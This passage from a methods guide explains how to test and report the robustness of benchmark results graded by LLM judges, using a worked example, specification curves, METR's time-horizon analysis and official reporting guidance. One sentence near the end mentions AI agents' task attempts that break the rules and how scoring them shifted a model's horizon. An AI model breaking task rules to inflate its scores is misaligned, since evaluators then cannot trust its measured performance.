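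A dated plan, or preregistration, shows readers which alternatives the evaluator chose in advance. Zhang and Yang wrote one for each of the six stages of their study of judge updates. Each plan fixed the prompts, code and analysis before any judge produced output for that stage. They logged 17 later amendments and labelled every test as confirmatory or exploratory. Someone who reanalyses a published benchmark has usually seen the main result already, but can still write and date a plan before running the alternatives.

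The evaluator should also save the judge's full replies, because the verdicts alone may not explain a change. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had two judges debate each verdict for up to three rounds. When the weakest judge debated a much stronger one, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software saved only the verdicts, and it recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a first-round reply. Yang and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

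The evaluator then reruns the main setup and each alternative without changes to measure each one's test-retest disagreement. Each setup needs its own rerun because the disagreement rate can differ between setups, as in Yorke's Arena-Hard experiment, where it ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% across eight setups.

Changing one choice at a time shows which ones affect the result. Testing combinations afterwards shows whether the effect of one choice depends on another, as the effect of a prompt often depends on the judge. The report should include every result, even from analyses that failed. Linde and colleagues note that researchers rarely publish computational failures, although these can reveal where a method fails. For example, if a judge refuses to grade a tenth of a benchmark's answers, the report should include that.

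### A worked report

The company's analysis gives these results, in percentage points. The subgroup intervals assume that coding and writing items are equally variable.

| Analysis | Gain of the new version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge | +3.0 | 0.8 to 5.2 |
| Main judge, unchanged repeat | +2.6 | 0.4 to 4.8 |
| Second judge | +1.1 | −1.2 to 3.4 |
| Main judge, coding items only | +5.5 | 2.4 to 8.6 |
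| Main judge, writing items only | +0.5 | −2.6 to 3.6 |

Several tempting sentences go beyond these data.

| Sentence | Problem |
|---|---|
| "The gain is robust to the choice of judge." | The second judge's interval includes zero. |
| "The gain disappears with a second judge." | The same interval also includes 3.0, the main estimate. |
| "A repeat confirmed that the new version is better." | The repeat used the same answers and the same judge, so it would reproduce any bias. |
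| "The new version is at least 2 points better." | The main judge's interval extends down to 0.8. |
| "The new version is no better at writing." | The gain on writing could be as large as 3.6 points. |

The data do support this statement: "The new version scored 3.0 points higher with our main judge, and regrading the same answers gave a similar gain. With a second judge, the gain was 1.1 points, with an interval that includes zero, so we are less sure of the improvement than we would be from the main result alone."

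That sentence does not mean that the judges disagree about the gain. Testing for disagreement requires a paired interval for the 1.9-point difference between their estimates, as with the two graders of the invented science benchmark. Because both judges graded the same answers, the interval's width depends on how strongly the judges' item-by-item score differences between the two versions are correlated.

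| Correlation between the judges | 95% interval for the 1.9-point difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.3 to 5.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 to 4.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 to 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 2.9 |

The same two published intervals are therefore compatible with a clear disagreement between the judges and with none. The company needs the saved verdicts to tell which is the case. For each item, it subtracts the current version's score from the new version's under each judge, then subtracts the second judge's result from the main judge's. The average over all items is 1.9, and a paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for that average. If the correlation is 0.7, the company can add that the second judge found a significantly smaller gain.

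Re-scoring results with a second judge doesn't show which judge is right. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) reports this kind of check well. GPT-4.1 re-scored 32,400 results that a Claude-based judge had graded. It accepted 2,175 that the first judge had rejected and rejected 218 that the first judge had accepted, but the study's main comparison remained positive. The researchers present this as a test of whether their conclusions survive a change of judge, and do not treat GPT-4.1 as the more accurate one.

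The difference between subgroups also needs its own test. The gain is 5.0 points larger on coding than on writing, with an interval from 0.6 to 9.4 (p = 0.03). This is fair evidence of a difference if the company planned only this split. If it tried three splits, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.017 and the result would not meet it.

Combining the two checks is more informative. Suppose the gain under the second judge was 4.9 points on coding (1.6 to 8.2) and −2.7 on writing (−6.0 to 0.6). Both judges' scores then show a clear improvement in coding, and neither set establishes a change in writing. Claiming that the judges disagree only about writing would need more data. Their estimates are 3.2 points apart on writing and 0.6 on coding, but with a correlation of 0.7 between the judges' estimates, the interval for the difference between those two gaps runs from −0.9 to 6.1, which includes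 zero.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Social scientists test combinations of choices systematically with multiverse analysis. Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced the term in 2016 for repeating an analysis on all the datasets that result from reasonable ways of processing the same raw data. Researchers now also use it for varying the statistical model. Linde and colleagues describe four steps: list the decisions that could have gone differently, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the rest. On a benchmark, for example, grading the first option letter in an answer makes no sense if the prompt tells the model to discuss every option first.

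Linde and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis on a study that had found that news outlets report more on China in countries that import more from it. They varied six decisions, such as the list of keywords and the minimum number of articles per outlet, which gave 144 combinations. The estimated effect of imports was positive in all of them, although some of the uncertainty intervals included zero.

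Uri Simonsohn and colleagues described the specification curve in 2020 as a way to display such results. Each specification is one complete set of choices. The researcher sorts the estimates by size, plots them as a curve, and marks the choices behind each estimate underneath, so the reader can see whether all the low estimates share a choice. Simonsohn and colleagues used the method on a well-known claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more damage, and found that the claim did not hold up under other reasonable specifications.

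For the company's assistant, two judges and three mixes of items give six specifications.

| Gain | Judge | Share of coding items |
|---|---|---|
| +4.5 | Main | 80% |
| +3.4 | Second | 80% |
| +3.0 | Main | 50% |
| +1.5 | Main | 20% |
| +1.1 | Second | 50% |
| −1.2 | Second | 20% |

In the table, the gain grows with the share of coding items under both judges, and the only negative result comes from combining the second judge with a benchmark of mostly writing items. An analysis that changed only one thing at a time from the main setup would have missed that negative result.

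*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which applies sensitivity analysis to published research, divides each estimate by the published one. A value of 1 means no change, and a negative value means the effect reversed. The paper's charts mark only the three decisions that most often invalidated the original result, which keeps them readable when there are many specifications.

Five of the company's six estimates are positive, but that doesn't give the new version an 83% chance of being better, because the share depends on which alternatives the company listed. Adding mixes with 60% and 70% coding would raise it to 9 of 10, while adding mixes with 10% and 30% coding would lower it to 7 of 10, without any new evidence about the assistant. To turn the share into a probability, the company would have to say how likely each specification is to be the right one. The six specifications also reuse the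 same answers, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If the new version's answers happened to be better than it usually gives, all six estimates would be too high.

Simonsohn and colleagues' method includes a joint test of all specifications. For a benchmark, the evaluator could swap the labels "new" and "current" on a random half of the items, recompute every estimate, and repeat this thousands of times. If the real curve is higher than almost all of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The p-value is the probability of a curve at least this high if the labels made no difference. It is not the probability that the new version is better, and the test can't detect a bias that the judges share.

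The list of alternatives can also leave out the choice that matters most. Awuni and colleagues recomputed their estimate of how much judges favor models from their own family under 72 specifications, which varied the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. Every estimate was positive, and the lowest was 3.9 points. But none of the 72 removed the Qwen judge from the panel. When they did so separately, the estimate fell from 6.7 to 3.7 points, which is still positive but shows that the size of the effect depended on one judge.

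### METR's analysis of its time horizons

In a March 2026 note, METR applied many of these ideas to its time horizons and listed each source of uncertainty with the size of its effect. The 80% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction | Not given separately |
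| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually small, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, with 0% to 60% possible | Perhaps 20% higher, with 0% to 50% possible |
| More complex statistical models | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

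The shape of the curve affects METR's horizon estimates because its standard method fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Models occasionally fail such tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. The suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours to constrain the long end of the curve, so a shallower curve crosses 50% later. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

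METR then tried 11 alternatives to the standard curve. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on any task, others gave every model the same slope, and others assumed no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the model most affected, the 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. METR concludes that reasonable choices of curve generally give estimates within its confidence intervals, but those intervals are very wide.

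METR checked which curves were plausible by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and testing how well it predicted the results on the omitted family. The curve that gave every model the same slope predicted best, but several other curves, including the standard one, did about as well, so we can't tell from the data which horizon is right.

METR's combinations also show why combining separately measured effects can be misleading. Correcting for errors in task lengths lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% from the published 11 hours 59 minutes with the standard curve. Using a common slope without that correction lowered it by about 30%. If the two effects were independent, applying both would give about 5 hours 20 minutes. The actual result was 7 hours 51 minutes, because the correction made little difference once the common slope was used. Other combinations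 lowered the horizon further. With only private tasks and the correction for task lengths, four curves gave horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, less than half the published figure. METR warns against putting much weight on these corrected figures, which come from extrapolation.

The note is a good model for benchmark reports because it gives the size of each effect instead of just calling the result robust. It also separates alternatives from mistakes: METR had recently found an error in its calculation that inflated some horizons, and it corrected the published figures rather than treating the old method as another option. But the note covers only some of the choices that affect a horizon. It leaves out how METR scores attempts that break the rules, and three months later that choice moved GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon from 11 hours to more than 270.

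### Reporting lists and official guidance

Three of the studies of LLM judges end with advice on what to report.

| | Fiedler | Yorke | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Whether the scores are corrected, and how | The alternative setups, chosen in advance | Ties, unreadable verdicts and the fallback rule |
| Judge quality | Sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals | | Effects of swapping the answers and adding padding |
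| Stability | Whether intervals include variation between judge runs | Change in the score and in individual outcomes, for each alternative and each unchanged repeat | Correlation between the errors of a jury's members |
| Comparisons | Difference in J between systems | Paired changes on the same prompts | Paired tests, corrected for their number |

The lists overlap only partly because they guard against different problems. Fiedler's is for checking whether a judge's scores are close to the truth, so an evaluator needs human labels or an answer key to follow it. Yorke's requires neither, but it can't reveal an error that a judge makes every time. The list by Yang and colleagues is the most useful for tracing where a score came from. All three include paired comparisons, but none includes recomputing the effect with different item weights.

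Fiedler's last item, the easiest to overlook, is that when the judge turns out to be poor, the evaluator should make a weaker claim rather than look for the correction that gives the most favourable estimate.

Official guidance is newer and more general. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft discusses sensitivity analyses, suggests reporting results for individual items as well as totals, and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for factors such as the prompt format. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because two agents can both succeed 70% of the time while one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks in each run. A developer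 can look for the cause of the first agent's failures, but nobody can predict which tasks the second will fail. NIST's separate February report adds that evaluators should disclose the assumptions behind their statistical model.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its guide, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The network is a group of government institutes from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide recommends preregistration, checking LLM judges against people on a representative sample, keeping separate logs for the tested model and the judge, and refining prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final result. Using several judges is optional. The guide does not cover the interpretation of results, so it has no rule for how much a result can change before an evaluator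 should stop calling it robust.

### Cost

A sensitivity analysis can need fewer judge calls than its number of specifications suggests. One judge needs 4,000 calls to grade both versions of the company's assistant. The 24 specifications mentioned at the start would need three judges, or 12,000 calls, because the evaluator can change the item weights and the rule for unreadable verdicts without running a judge again. Running each judge twice would double that. Yorke's experiment took 17,000 calls for 500 prompts because it had 17 runs and judged each pair of answers in both orders.

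With a small budget, it makes sense to start with the free recalculations, then repeat the main judge, then add a second one. If the second judge is expensive, it can grade a random sample of the items, but its results will be less precise. Grading 500 of the company's 2,000 items would make the second judge's interval twice as wide, about ±4.6 points. For a routine judge update, Zhang and Yang's test on anchor items takes only about 200 calls. Linde and colleagues recommend testing a few important combinations instead of every possible one, and choosing them in advance because the choice can itself influence the result.

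### Selective reporting and implausible alternatives

An evaluator who wants a result to look robust can run six alternative analyses and publish only the three that agree with it, or add near-copies of the main method, such as three judges from the same model family. A dated plan and a complete list of the analyses make both practices easier to spot.

The result of even a careful robustness check can depend on how the researcher defines the measure. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke reports an excess of 28.2 points for the label-only setup, measured against the average test-retest disagreement of the label-only and default setups. The excess is 20.5 points when measured against the default setup's disagreement alone, and 36.0 points when measured against the label-only setup's alone. Yorke reports all three figures, so readers can see that the excess is large under each definition.

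Conversely, a critic can make any result look fragile by including bad alternatives. A judge that passes answers at random has a J of zero, so on average it would show no difference between any two systems. Less extreme cases are harder to recognize. Suppose human labels show that the company's main judge has a J of 0.8 and the second judge a J of 0.3, each the same for both versions of the assistant. Dividing each judge's observed gain by its J gives true gains of 3.75 and 3.7 points, which are almost identical. The second judge's observed gain of 1.1 points would then be small only because that judge makes so many mistakes.

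Evaluators should hold every alternative to the same standard as the main method before comparing their results. For judges, that means checking them on human-labelled answers from both systems. METR checked its curves in a similar way with its test on missing task families. If the evaluator discovers only after the comparison that an alternative is poor, the report should still include its result and explain the problem. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the evaluator rejected the alternative because of its flaws or because of its result.

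### A reporting template

The right-hand column fills in the template for the company's assistant, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between the judges and no human labels.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new version passes more items than the current one, with coding and writing weighted equally |
| What would overturn it | An interval entirely below zero under any planned alternative |
| Items and outputs | 2,000 items, one stored answer per version; model versions and dates |
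| Main grader | Judge version, provider, prompt, settings, parsing rule and share of unreadable verdicts |
| Plan | Date; two judges and one split into subgroups; any later additions |
| Main result | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) |
| Unchanged repeat | +2.6 (0.4 to 4.8); share of verdicts that changed; second judge not repeated |
| Second judge | +1.1 (−1.2 to 3.4); paired difference from main judge 1.9 (0.2 to 3.6) |
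| Subgroups, main judge | Coding +5.5 (2.4 to 8.6), writing +0.5 (−2.6 to 3.6); difference 5.0 (0.6 to 9.4) |
| Subgroups, second judge | Coding +4.9 (1.6 to 8.2), writing −2.7 (−6.0 to 0.6) |
| Judge accuracy | Unknown for both judges |
| Failed or omitted analyses | None |
| Files | Outputs, full judge replies, item scores and code |
| Conclusion | Both judges found that the new version is better at coding. Neither found a clear change in writing, and the overall gain was smaller with the second judge. |
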